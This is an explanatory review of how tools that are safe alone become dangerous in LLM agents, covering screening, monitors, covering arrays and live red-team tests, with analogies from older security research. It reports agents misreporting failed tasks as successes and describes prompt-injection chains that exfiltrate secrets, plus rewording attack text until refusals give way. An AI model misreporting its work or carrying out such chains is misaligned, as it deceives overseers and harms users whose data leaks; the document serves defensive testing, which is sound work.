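The safety of a fixed set of tools is easy to decide, but a similar question about operating systems has no general answer. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

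Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a subject that owns the next one, and the rights record the tape's symbols and the machine's position and state. When the machine moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict this for all machines.

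The two models give different results because commands in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman model can create new subjects and objects, while Spera's model fixes the set of capabilities in advance. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited* notes that the safety question becomes decidable when commands cannot create anything, because the system is then finite. The question remains undecidable when commands cannot delete or destroy anything, so the power to delete rights does not explain the difference. Joint preconditions do not explain it either, since both models have them.

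Harrison and colleagues proved that checking whether an access right can leak is PSPACE-complete even in a finite system, where commands cannot create new subjects or objects. Every known method can therefore take exponential time. The closure in Spera's model is much faster to compute because agents never lose a capability and each arc lists its exact preconditions.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found one error in the 1976 paper's proof about systems whose commands perform a single operation and another in its mapping between two versions of the safety question. The main undecidability result still stands.

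An agent that can install skills or write its own tools is closer to the 1976 model because it can create new components. A screener can still check each new set before the agent uses it, but it may have no general way to predict every set the agent could build. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, just as Harrison and colleagues didn't rule out proofs about particular operating systems.

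### Three-way failures in agents that change themselves

Joint dependencies seem to be common in ordinary agent work. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. Comparing travel prices, for example, requires both a flight search and a hotel search. However, the figure measures useful dependencies, not dangerous ones, and its origin is unclear because Spera's Datalog paper attributes the same figure to a telecoms company's agent.

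*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangerous combinations in agents that revise their own harness, meaning the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the model. In the paper's illustration, one update adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account on a list, and another adds an account to the list. Bob gets an account to use only when both updates are made.

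The researchers generated updates with existing methods, without an attacker. They ran the agent on the model Qwen3-32B in three test environments. For each pair of updates to different components, they compared the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and could still do its task with each update alone. For triples, they compared all eight configurations, and the seven without all three updates had to pass. If the full triple then failed, no single update or pair had produced that failure.

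| Environment | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few eligible triples to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 triples are direct evidence that checking every pair can miss real failures. They don't show how common such failures are, and Zhang and colleagues did not set out to measure that. The AgentDojo triples combined one memory update, one tool update and nine prompt updates with 60 versions of a single refund task, so all 15 failures there involved the same memory update and tool update.

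Some of the failures could also be due to chance, and the paper gives no results for repeated runs. Suppose an agent misbehaved at random in one run out of nine, whatever its configuration. It would pass all seven smaller configurations about 44% of the time, and in 11% of those cases it would then fail on the triple, which is almost exactly the AgentDojo rate. The researchers did check each run's records for evidence that the violation depended on the combination, which makes chance less likely, but repeated runs would be a better test.

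Zhang and colleagues then built a monitor that uses a hypergraph to decide which actions to check. Each edge of the hypergraph connects updates that might affect the same action. When the harness changes, the monitor proposes new edges only in the part of the graph near the change, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a run, the monitor checks an action when every update on an edge is active, and blocks the action if it is unsafe.

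The monitor reduced the 43 pair failures to 3, while checking every action reduced them to 1. The monitor checked only 20–34% of actions and added 20–33 seconds to each task, compared with 81–140 seconds for checking them all. The reported tests cover only pairs, although three-way failures were a main reason for using a hypergraph. The monitor also applied each benchmark's own safety criteria, and a monitor in ordinary use would have no ready-made criteria.

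### Choosing which combinations to test

A monitor acts only when a dangerous combination occurs during use. To find such combinations earlier, a tester can run the agent in every configuration of components switched on or off. Five tools have 2⁵ = 32 configurations, and each additional tool doubles the number.

A covering array is a subset of the possible configurations that includes every combination of settings for any two components, or for any three or more in a stronger array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four parameters, in which 9 tests cover all valid pairs of values, while the full set has 34 tests. It also cites studies of ordinary software in which testing all pairs would have revealed over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%, though those shares may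 not hold for agents.

Six configurations cover all pairs of settings for the example agent:

| Configuration | `save_file` | `run_tests` | `read_issues` | `read_file` | `send_message` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On | Off | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | Off | On | On | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

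The table includes every combination of on and off for any two tools. But none of its six configurations has `read_issues`, `read_file` and `send_message` all on, so a tester could run all six and never see the theft. Covering every combination for any three tools takes ten configurations, five with only one tool on and five with only one tool off.

The saving is greater for large sets of tools. Ten configurations are enough to cover all pairs of settings for 100 tools. The tester leaves every tool off in one configuration and switches each tool on in a different set of five of the other nine configurations. There are 126 such sets of five, which is enough for 100 tools, and any two of them overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once.

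This guarantee covers only which tools are available, not what the agent does with them. With 50 tools switched on, the agent may use only three. The theft also requires the agent to call its three tools in one particular order out of six possible orders. The tester can influence the order through the task but can't fix it, because the model chooses each call.

The model's choices also vary from run to run, so a configuration that passes once may fail the next time. If the theft occurs in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs of that configuration for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299 runs.

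Running each of the ten configurations 29 times would take 290 runs. The maintainer could instead use the closure to identify the two minimal unsafe triples and run each 145 times. That would give about a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works in 2% of runs. The covering array is still useful for finding hazards that nobody has written into the hypergraph.

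## Testing flagged combinations by running the agent

A static screen can find a dangerous combination, but it can't determine whether a model would carry out the harmful sequence. A live test gives the agent the flagged tools and a task, then records what it does. The test can also expose mistakes in the screen, such as flagging a sequence that requires a login the agent doesn't have.

### What a fair test needs

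Suppose the maintainer wants to know whether a stranger could use `read_issues`, `read_file` and `send_message` to steal the deployment settings. The maintainer copies the project to an isolated machine, puts a fake password in the settings and connects `send_message` to a dummy server. A copy of the tracker contains an issue with the stranger's instruction. The maintainer asks the agent to summarise the new issues, then checks whether the fake password reached the dummy server.

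Li and colleagues used a second machine on a closed local network as the attacker. Blocking the network would also be safe, but then every leak would fail, whatever the agent tried.

A single run can't establish what caused a leak, so the maintainer also needs comparisons:

| Run | Tools | Text or request | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | All three | Issue with the planted instruction | A leak confirms the hazard for this model and set-up |
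| One tool removed | Each of the three pairs | The same issue | A leak means that the attack doesn't need all three tools |
| No attacker | All three | An ordinary bug report | A leak means that the agent exposes the password by accident |
| Direct request | All three | The maintainer asks the agent to send the settings | No leak means that the set-up is broken or the model refuses the act itself |

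Each row needs repeated runs because the model's choices vary.

The check on the dummy server is necessary because an agent's own account of its work is unreliable. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on office and household tasks in simulated apps, some of which contained planted hazards. When an agent failed a task with all the hazards present, it still reported success in its final message 88% of the time, averaged over the models.

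Testers also have to look for unwanted side effects, because an agent can cause them while still finishing its task. In one of Lia and Dipta's runs, Claude Sonnet 5 paid a coworker $200 twice after an error message. The run still met all eleven requirements of the task's original checker, which looked at who had received money and the amount of each payment but didn't look for duplicates.

A test can also fail to expose the agent to the danger. In runs with all the hazards, text that Lia and Dipta planted in records reached the agent only 56.0% of the time. Agents followed the text in 10.2% of these runs overall, and in 19.5% of the runs where they read it. Without a record of what the agent read, a tester can't distinguish a model that resists an attack from one that never received it.

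### ChainFuzzer: driving the agent along a risky chain

Writing such tests by hand is practical for five tools but not for hundreds. *ChainFuzzer* automates the work by adapting fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Its procedure is:

1. Search the tools' code for functions that run commands or code, make network requests, query databases or fill in templates. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can influence what such a function receives.
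2. Work backwards from each sink to tools that could supply its input, either directly or through something shared, such as a file. A language model then discards chains that make no sense as a task.
3. Write a request that should lead the agent through the chain, run it, and compare the agent's calls with the intended ones. Where they differ, repair the request, for example by adding a step that creates a missing file. Accept the request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
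4. Place attack text in the request or in outside content that the agent reads, and check at the sink whether it takes effect. If the model refuses, vary the text and try again.

The researchers applied this to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools, all running on GPT-5.1. They found 199 sinks and 2,388 candidate chains, and obtained reliable requests for 2,213 of the chains. The tests confirmed 365 distinct vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Testing an application took an average of 3.4 hours and about six million tokens.

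Step 3 was essential. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95.45% after repairs. A tester who skipped the repairs would have seen no harm in most runs simply because the agent didn't follow the chain. Without step 3, the system found only 96 vulnerabilities.

Varying the attack text had a similar effect. On 100 vulnerabilities that the full method had already confirmed, the original text worked in 18.2% of attempts and the varied texts in 88.6%. Selecting the sample this way inflates the second figure. Even so, a model's refusal of one wording is poor evidence that it would refuse others.

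The requests in these tests spell out the steps for the agent, so the results show that the chains can do harm, but not that ordinary users would trigger them. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attack text was in the user's own request. Such attacks are a threat to an agent that a company offers to the public, but the maintainer of the example project has no reason to attack their own machine. The other 140 cases, where the attack text came from outside content, are closer to the maintainer's situation.

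In the example, *ChainFuzzer* would also miss the password sent to an outside address, because it tests only for attacks on commands, code, internal network addresses, databases and templates. Its rule for sinks could exclude `run_tests` too, because that tool may take no input.

### SafeAudit: finding what existing tests miss

*ChainFuzzer* tests for attacks, but an agent can also do damage when an honest user gives it a vague instruction. SafeAudit, which Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Tests the Testers?*, generates tests for such damage in two phases. A language model first lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might need and works out how each could go wrong. For example, a search may return two matches, and the agent may pick one without asking. The model then turns each of these patterns into concrete cases that vary the user, the setting and how much freedom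 the agent has. In the main experiment, 25 patterns with 20 cases each gave 500 tests per environment.

One of the resulting tests involved two email threads. The agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email that might have been malicious. Each tool call was plausible on its own, but the agent passed the wrong information from one to the next.

SafeAudit's other purpose is to estimate how much an existing benchmark leaves out. Chen and colleagues argue that a new failure is covered already if a rule learned from the benchmark would have prevented it. They measure this as follows:

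1. For each test in the benchmark, a language model writes a short rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour.
2. A program picks a small set of rules that covers the benchmark, and a person removes duplicates.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they rerun the new tests that are still unsafe and drop any that a judge model now considers safe.
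4. The tests left at the end are uncovered:

uncovered rate = tests still unsafe after the last rule ÷ all new tests

Chen and colleagues took four environments from each of three benchmarks and report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour remained uncovered, which is true on average but not in every case. With three inexpensive models, the mean uncovered rate was about 46% for Agent-SafetyBench, 35% for ToolSafety and 13% for AgentHarm, where every rate was below 20%. SafeAudit's tests gave a higher uncovered rate than tests from two simpler generators in 31 of 36 comparisons.

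The rate also depends on the model under test. In the same five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. A model that applies a rule sensibly to new situations makes the benchmark look more complete than it is.

Another problem is that the judge model is only 91.5% accurate, so a rate near 9%, such as GPT-5's, could consist largely of judge errors. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the rate for one set of email tests fell from 56.4% to 45.8%. The reruns, by contrast, lower the rate, because each added rule gives a test another chance to pass. Even if none of the rules helped, a test that fails in 90% of runs would fail all ten reruns only 35% of the time.

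### Trials in which harm needed both skills

Neither method isolates the effect of combining tools. That requires running the same task with and without each tool. Xie and colleagues did this for 150 pairs of skills in simulated environments. In each pair, one skill could only look up things such as files or devices, and the other could act on them. Nine models attempted each case five times under each condition.

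| Skills available | Average rate of harm | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Lookup skill only | 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Action skill only | 1.4% | 0.7% and 1.7% |
| Both, with a neutral request | 33.6% | 0.0% and 91.5% |
| Both, with an explicit request | 35.9% | 0.7% and 92.5% |

The neutral request described an ordinary task, while the explicit one told the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other.

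Xie and colleagues counted a trial as harmful only if the lookup skill found a target, the action skill changed that same target, and the environment recorded the change. This is a strict check on effects, but a trial with one skill could hardly ever meet it, so the near-zero rates in the first three rows are mostly a result of the scoring. The more informative result is that agents often completed the harmful sequence when the request didn't ask for it.

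The trust-transfer trials had a better control, because the agent could install the harmful skill whether or not another skill had given it a favourable review. The five models installed it in an average of 1.1% of trials without a favourable review and 83.9% with one. The review therefore caused the increase, rather than the availability of a second skill.

The evidence on authorisation confusion is weaker. An ordinary description of a related task, with no advice from another skill, raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. Strong advice from another skill raised it to 34.0%, so more than half of the total increase occurred without any input from a second skill. In a subset of 52 cases, plain findings from another skill led to fewer risky approvals (18.4%) than the task description alone (35.1%).

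### Trials in which the skills made no difference

*When Safe Skills Collide* tested some of SkillReact's flagged pairs on live models and found nearly the opposite. The tests focused on the dropper pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and then runs it. The researchers gave the model the text of both skills and asked it directly to carry out the sequence. Three Claude models could issue real commands, with approval prompts switched off. The researchers counted the commands each model issued, whether or not anything was downloaded.

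The models responded very differently to the same request. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both steps every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. The researchers also sent the request to six models from other companies, without giving them tools, and judged their written replies. Three of these models complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in one.

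A control then kept the request fixed and changed only the skills. Each of the six models replied three times under each condition:

| Skills in the model's instructions | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill of the flagged pair | 11 or 12 of 18, depending on the skill |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The flagged pair of skills was no more dangerous than an unrelated pair. Compliance was highest without skills, but three replies per model are too few to show that adding skills makes models more cautious. The control also leaves out Haiku 4.5, the Claude model that complied most readily. In addition, a reply that agrees to do something is weaker evidence than an attempted command.

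### Whether the request names the harmful act

The results disagree partly because the requests were worded differently. In the SkillReact control, the request already named the harmful act, so a model that would comply needed nothing from the skills. Compliance was already 17 of 18 without any skills, so adding a dangerous pair could barely increase it. In Xie and colleagues' neutral condition, the agent had to get the target from one skill and reach it through the other.

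But wording can't be the whole explanation. When Xie and colleagues made the request explicit, the average rate of harm rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by more than five points (from 30.0% to 41.9%). Whether the agent could have done the same thing without the skills seems to matter more. Removing a skill from their agent took away an ability it needed, while removing one from the SkillReact control only shortened the text the model read.

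An experiment could separate these explanations by testing both kinds of request, each with and without the skills, while keeping the agent's general tools the same and scoring effects in every condition. Neither study did all of this.

An ordinary request tests whether the combination leads the agent into harm that nobody asked for, while a request that names the act tests whether the model will misuse its tools on demand. The second result is useful but provides little information about a particular pair of tools. The maintainer of the example project should therefore make the ordinary request, which asks the agent to summarise issues, the main test and use the direct request to check that the set-up works.

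### Hazards met singly and together

Lia and Dipta compared single and combined hazards on a much larger scale. They started from 618 tasks in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated everyday apps. For each task, they built a clean version, one version for each suitable hazard, and one with all of those hazards together. This gave 3,678 test environments and 202,290 runs. They first ran an agent that did nothing in every environment, to make sure that planting a hazard hadn't completed part of the task.

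The table shows how much of a model's success on clean tasks was lost when each hazard was present alone, as a share averaged over the 16 models.

| Hazard | What the agent meets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 42.2% |
| Fault | An app returns an error without indicating whether the action took effect | 21.8% |
| Boundary | Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't require | 19.3% |
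| Injection | Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 9.7% |

With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, a drop of 38.2 points. The four separate drops add up to 67.3 points, so the hazards often caused the same tasks to fail.

However, 18.9% of the failures flagged in combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and another 21.1% appeared in more than one.

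Lia and Dipta treat the 18.9% as an upper limit on real interactions between hazards. Chance could account for much of it, because they matched each combined run with only one run per single hazard. If a hazard causes a certain mistake in 80% of runs, regardless of what else is present, a mistake seen in the combined run would be missing from the matching single-hazard run 20% of the time, even without any interaction. To rule this out, a tester would have to compare failure rates over many runs of the same task.

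Still, testing each hazard once would have missed nearly a fifth of the failures. This figure doesn't apply directly to tools that are safe alone, because each of these hazards was harmful by itself.

### When a test finds no harm

A test without harm lowers the estimated risk for the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the combination is safe. In one set of 27 SkillReact trials, the researchers put the harmful request in planted text, and no trial led to a forbidden call. If every trial had the same chance of harm, the result is still compatible with a rate of about 10%. Li and colleagues also used planted text, but with other models, agent frameworks and attacks, and they succeeded with most of their chains.

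A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the tester can confirm that the agent read the planted text, that the chain works when the user asks for it directly, and that several wordings of the attack failed. Otherwise, the agent may have passed only because the test was weak.

Even a careful test can become outdated when the model changes, and newer models are not always safer. With Xie and colleagues' neutral request, the rate of harm was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5. But in their trust-transfer trials, the rate fell from 100% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. Shah and Kathrotia's results also differed between versions of Gemini Flash.

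Sometimes the original test can't be repeated because the model has been retired. SkillReact first used a version of Claude Opus 4 that issued no forbidden commands in 81 trials, but Anthropic then retired it. Its replacement in the study, Opus 4.7, issued the download in eight of nine trials. The two sets of trials also differed in other ways, so the model may not explain the whole change, but the earlier result clearly did not predict the later one.

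The maintainer should therefore record the model version, the host program, the tool descriptions and the request with every result. The static screen's flag still applies when the model changes, since the tools can still do the same things. If the test found no harm, the maintainer can lower the combination's priority, but should keep the flag and run the test again before switching models.

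## Hazard patterns that carry over from other software

Software components that were harmless on their own caused damage in combination long before AI agents existed, in compilers, phones and telephone exchanges. People who screen agents have borrowed several hazard patterns from research on those systems. The methods for detecting the patterns are harder to reuse, because many of them depend on connections that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a language model makes the connections between an agent's tools at run time.

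### The confused deputy

Around 1977, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident with some inessential details changed. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

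The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user. It used the operators' authority to write statistics and should have used only the user's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to each write. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

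Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. The word has an older sense here than in hazard screening, and means a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a reference to the output file, and the operators would give it one to the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to it to give the compiler.

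In the example agent, a stranger names the deployment settings in an issue, and the agent opens them with `read_file` because the maintainer has authorised it to read private files. A screener can look for this pattern, in which a component acts on one party's requests with another party's authority. Almost any agent that reads outside text fits it, so the pattern is useful only if it also includes a harmful outcome, such as the outgoing message in Willison's trifecta.

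The repair needs more adaptation for agents than the pattern does. In Tymshare's compiler, one file name was fixed in the code and the other came from the user, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model receives everyone's text in one context and can misattribute it, so the host has to attach the authority outside the model. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, recommends capabilities for agents for this reason. If the host gave `read_file` references only to the files the maintainer had picked for the task, a request for the settings would fail even if the model tried to carry it out.

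This works best when the maintainer knows in advance which files the agent will need. Fixing a crash might require any source file, and giving the agent a reference to the whole machine would bring the problem back. Some tasks also require both a private file and an outgoing message. The agent then has a legitimate reason to hold both references, and a stranger can still try to make it use them together.

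*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks. It relates the definition to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted data cannot influence trusted operations. The definition applies to programs in a formal language, where one can work out what influences what. With an LLM agent, a cautious screener has to assume that an issue filed by a stranger influences every tool call the agent makes after reading it.

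### Permission leakage between Android apps

Android keeps apps apart and gives each one only the permissions listed in its manifest, a file that comes with the app. Apps can still send each other messages, called intents. An intent may name its recipient or just describe an action, such as viewing a web page. If it only describes an action, Android looks for an app that has declared it can handle that action. Permission leakage occurs when an app without permission to do something gets another app to do it.

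*COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) reports an example involving a dictionary app and a podcast player. The dictionary had no internet permission, but it sent web addresses in a form the player accepted. The player had internet permission and did not check whether the sender had it too. The dictionary was harmless, but a malicious app could have used the same route to open a fake payment page.

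An earlier screen, Kirin, checked manifests against rules about dangerous sets of permissions. For example, no app should be able both to receive and to write text messages. Kirin checked one app at a time, so two apps with one of these permissions each would both pass. COVERT applies the rules to combinations in three steps:

1. It reads each app's manifest and code to find its permissions, the messages it can send and receive, and any unguarded path from an incoming message to a protected operation.
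2. It combines these summaries with a formal description of how Android delivers messages.
3. A logic solver searches for a combination that breaks a rule.

In a collection of malicious apps, Kirin's rules detected 30 violations in single apps. The combined versions of the rules detected 52, including the original 30.

Bagheri and colleagues also ran COVERT on 50 open-source apps, checked its 30 warnings by hand, and confirmed 18 (60%). ComDroid, an older tool that analysed apps singly, had a confirmation rate of 27.6% in its own evaluation, so the comparison is rough. Some of COVERT's false alarms came from apps that built a message's identifying text while running, because COVERT assumed every possible value when it could not work out the text. It could also report paths that an app's own conditions ruled out.

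One false alarm linked a relaxation app to a messaging app that would send a text for any app that called it. The relaxation app's message lacked the necessary fields, so it could not trigger a text, but a different app could still have abused the messaging app. Such a warning is false only if the screener is judging the pair rather than the component.

In *MR-Droid*, Liu, Cai and colleagues applied the idea to 11,996 popular free apps from Google Play and found 12,986,254 pairs with at least one link. To avoid comparing every app with every other, their program grouped senders and receivers by the type of message they handle. The analysis took less than 25 hours on 15 machines. The program then scored each pair for possible collusion, based on how the apps were linked, whether the links carried data and whether one app gained a permission through the other.

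| Collusion risk | Pairs | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 169 | 169 | 14 |
| Low | 12,986,079 | 10 | 0 |

In one confirmed pair, an app for sharing project documents sent the user's name, email address and password to another app by the same developer, without the user's knowledge.

The ranking is a good guide to where a reviewer should start, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining pairs are safe, because Liu and colleagues checked only ten of them. If one in 100,000 low-risk pairs colluded, about 130 pairs would do so, more than six times the 20 they confirmed. MR-Droid also scored single apps for other risks, such as having their messages intercepted. Most false alarms among the high-risk apps came from message fields that the program could not resolve and so matched to every possible receiver.

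The example agent has the same structure, since the model carries text from `read_file` to `send_message`. *When Safe Skills Collide* took its method of checking pairs from this Android research, along with a known weakness of that method. Elish et al. (2018) note in *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks* that permission-based rules are too coarse to separate harmless flows from colluding ones.

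Android researchers could improve on screening by permissions alone because the system delivers a message only to an app that can receive it. In MR-Droid's collection, the average app was linked to 9.9% of the others. LLM agents have no such delivery filter, since any tool that accepts text can receive almost anything in the context. KnotScryer's handoff conditions are an attempt to infer the links that an Android developer would have declared.

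### Return-oriented programming

Many computers mark each part of their memory as either writable or executable, but never both. An attacker who manages to write hostile code into memory then can't run it. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, introduced a way around this protection that adds no code at all. In a typical attack:

1. The attacker uses a bug to overwrite the stack, where a program keeps the addresses to which it will return after finishing each function.
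2. The attacker writes a list of addresses there. Each one points to a short fragment of the program's own code that ends in a return instruction.
3. The processor runs the first fragment, reaches the return and takes the next address from the list. It continues in this way to the end.

A gadget is a set of such addresses and data that does one small job, such as adding two numbers. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues used fragments of the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, to build gadgets that could perform any computation on two very different processors. Intel instructions vary in length, so an attacker can start partway through one and find useful fragments that the programmers never intended. In *Q Exploit Hardening Made Easy*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley automated the search for gadgets. Their system could build an attack from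 the code of 80% of the programs larger than 20 KB in a standard Linux directory.

Li and colleagues compare clean skills that an attacker chains together to gadgets. In the example agent, the stranger's issue corresponds to the overwritten stack because it lists the steps (save this test, then run the tests) that `save_file` and `run_tests` carry out. Roemer and colleagues concluded that keeping out malicious code does not keep out malicious computation. Their conclusion also applies to a marketplace that scans each skill for malicious content.

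Return-oriented programming needs a bug that gives the attacker control of the stack. An attack on an agent needs no such bug, because the agent is designed to take its next step from text. The attack is less predictable, though, since a model may refuse or do something else, while a fragment of machine code (a "gadget") does the same thing every time. Removing one tool can also end the attack, because an agent has a few powerful tools, whereas gadgets are so small and plentiful that an attacker can usually replace a missing one.

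Some defenders have tried to measure safety by counting gadgets, especially after debloating, which means removing code that a program's users don't need. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) found that in a significant number of realistic cases where the count fell, debloating also introduced new gadgets that made the program less secure. The paper proposes measuring what an attacker could do with the remaining gadgets instead of counting them.

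The same mistake is possible with agents, because having fewer tools or flags does not by itself make an agent safer. If the maintainer replaces `save_file` and `run_tests` with a single command-line tool, the number of tools falls from five to four and the number of combinations from 26 to 11, but the agent can now run any command on the machine.

Roemer and colleagues report that defences which looked for suspicious return instructions failed against a variant of the attack that used none. A filter that looks for particular injection wordings is likely to fail similarly against injections worded differently. Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity, which determines in advance which jumps a program may make and prevents all others. This would be the better model for agents, but it relies on source code to determine the permitted jumps. An agent has no equivalent unless a developer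 writes down the permitted sequences of calls.

### Conflict matrices for separation of duties

Businesses divide sensitive work between people so that no employee can commit fraud alone. A clerk who adds suppliers to the accounts should not also approve payments, because that clerk could invent a supplier and pay its invoices. Auditors record such rules in a conflict matrix, a table that lists duties along both edges and marks each pair that one person must not have. Software can compare each employee's permissions with the matrix.

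Looking up a pair of duties in the matrix is easy, but someone must first fill it in by judging every pair. The matrix gives false alarms when a restriction it doesn't record keeps two duties apart, as when a clerk can add suppliers for one subsidiary but approve payments only for another.

SkillReact's forbidden pairs amount to a conflict matrix for an agent's capabilities, and its two flags on the example agent are such conflicts. Looking up a pair doesn't require declared connections, so the matrix works for agents much as it does for employees. However, an ordinary matrix lists only pairs, so it can't represent the theft that involves three tools.

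The usual remedy for a conflict between duties is to give one of them to somebody else. This transfers poorly to LLM agents because it depends on the second person judging independently. Suppose a false invoice fools each of two clerks 2% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools both 0.04% of the time. But if the maintainer divides the tools between two agents that run on the same model and read the same text, whatever fools one will often fool the other, and the invoice could fool both close to 2% of the time.

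Approval from another component may even increase the risk. In Xie and colleagues' trials, a favourable review from one skill led agents to install a harmful one. Moving `send_message` to a second agent therefore does little to reduce the risk if that agent sends whatever the first one passes to it.

### Feature interaction in telephone systems

Telephone companies ran into this problem when they began adding services such as call forwarding. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defines a feature as an increment of functionality and describes a system as a base plus features, B + F₁ + F₂ and so on. Computer-controlled switches made features possible in the 1960s, and according to *About Feature Interaction*, the industry has recognised interactions between features as an important problem since the early 1980s. *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications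 systems*, a survey of work from 1988 to 1998, calls these interactions a major obstacle to introducing new services.

Suppose Ann blocks calls from her phone to an expensive number, and Ben forwards his calls to that number. When Ann rings Ben, her call reaches the number she blocked. Both features work as their designers specified, because blocking checks the number Ann dials and forwarding takes effect later.

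One way to define an interaction is to give each feature a property that it should guarantee. Two features interact badly if

B + F₁ satisfies P₁ and B + F₂ satisfies P₂, but B + F₁ + F₂ does not satisfy both.

The agent can fail just as Ann's phone did. Even if the host restricts `send_message` to one internal chat channel, a forwarding rule might copy everything there to an outside contractor. An agent can also have two skills that respond to the same event. For example, one skill might file crash logs privately while another posts them for discussion. If both descriptions match the maintainer's request, the agent may use the wrong skill.

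In *Feature interaction*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues divide the research into software engineering approaches, formal methods and online techniques, which deal with interactions while the network is running. Formal methods need an exact account of when a feature acts and what it does next. A skill has only a prose description, and the model decides whether a task matches it, so a formal proof would establish little about an agent's behaviour. Online techniques look more promising because they respond to what the system does.

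The comparison in the definition can also be applied to agents, using trial runs instead of a proof. Zhang and colleagues tested harness updates this way. The tester also has to state what property the agent's behaviour should have. Otherwise, every change in behaviour looks like an interaction, even an intended one, such as call forwarding changing where a call goes.

### McCullough's result on secure systems

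Non-interference is a strict standard for keeping secrets, under which nothing a public observer sees can depend on secret inputs. Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each meet this standard but fail it when connected, as *When Safe Skills Collide* recounts.

A pair of message counters illustrates how this can happen. Systems A and B send each other confidential messages in unpredictable numbers, and A also receives secret messages from outside. At a certain moment, each system publishes whether the number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Let e be the number of secret messages from outside, a the number from A to B, and b the number from B to A. The published results are:

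A: (e + a + b) mod 2

B: (a + b) mod 2

An observer who sees only A's result learns nothing about e, because A could have sent either an odd or an even number of messages. B's result also reveals nothing about the messages B received, because B sends an unpredictable number too. But connecting the systems makes the random traffic the same on both sides, so an observer who sees both results can subtract one from the other to cancel it out and learn whether e is odd or even.

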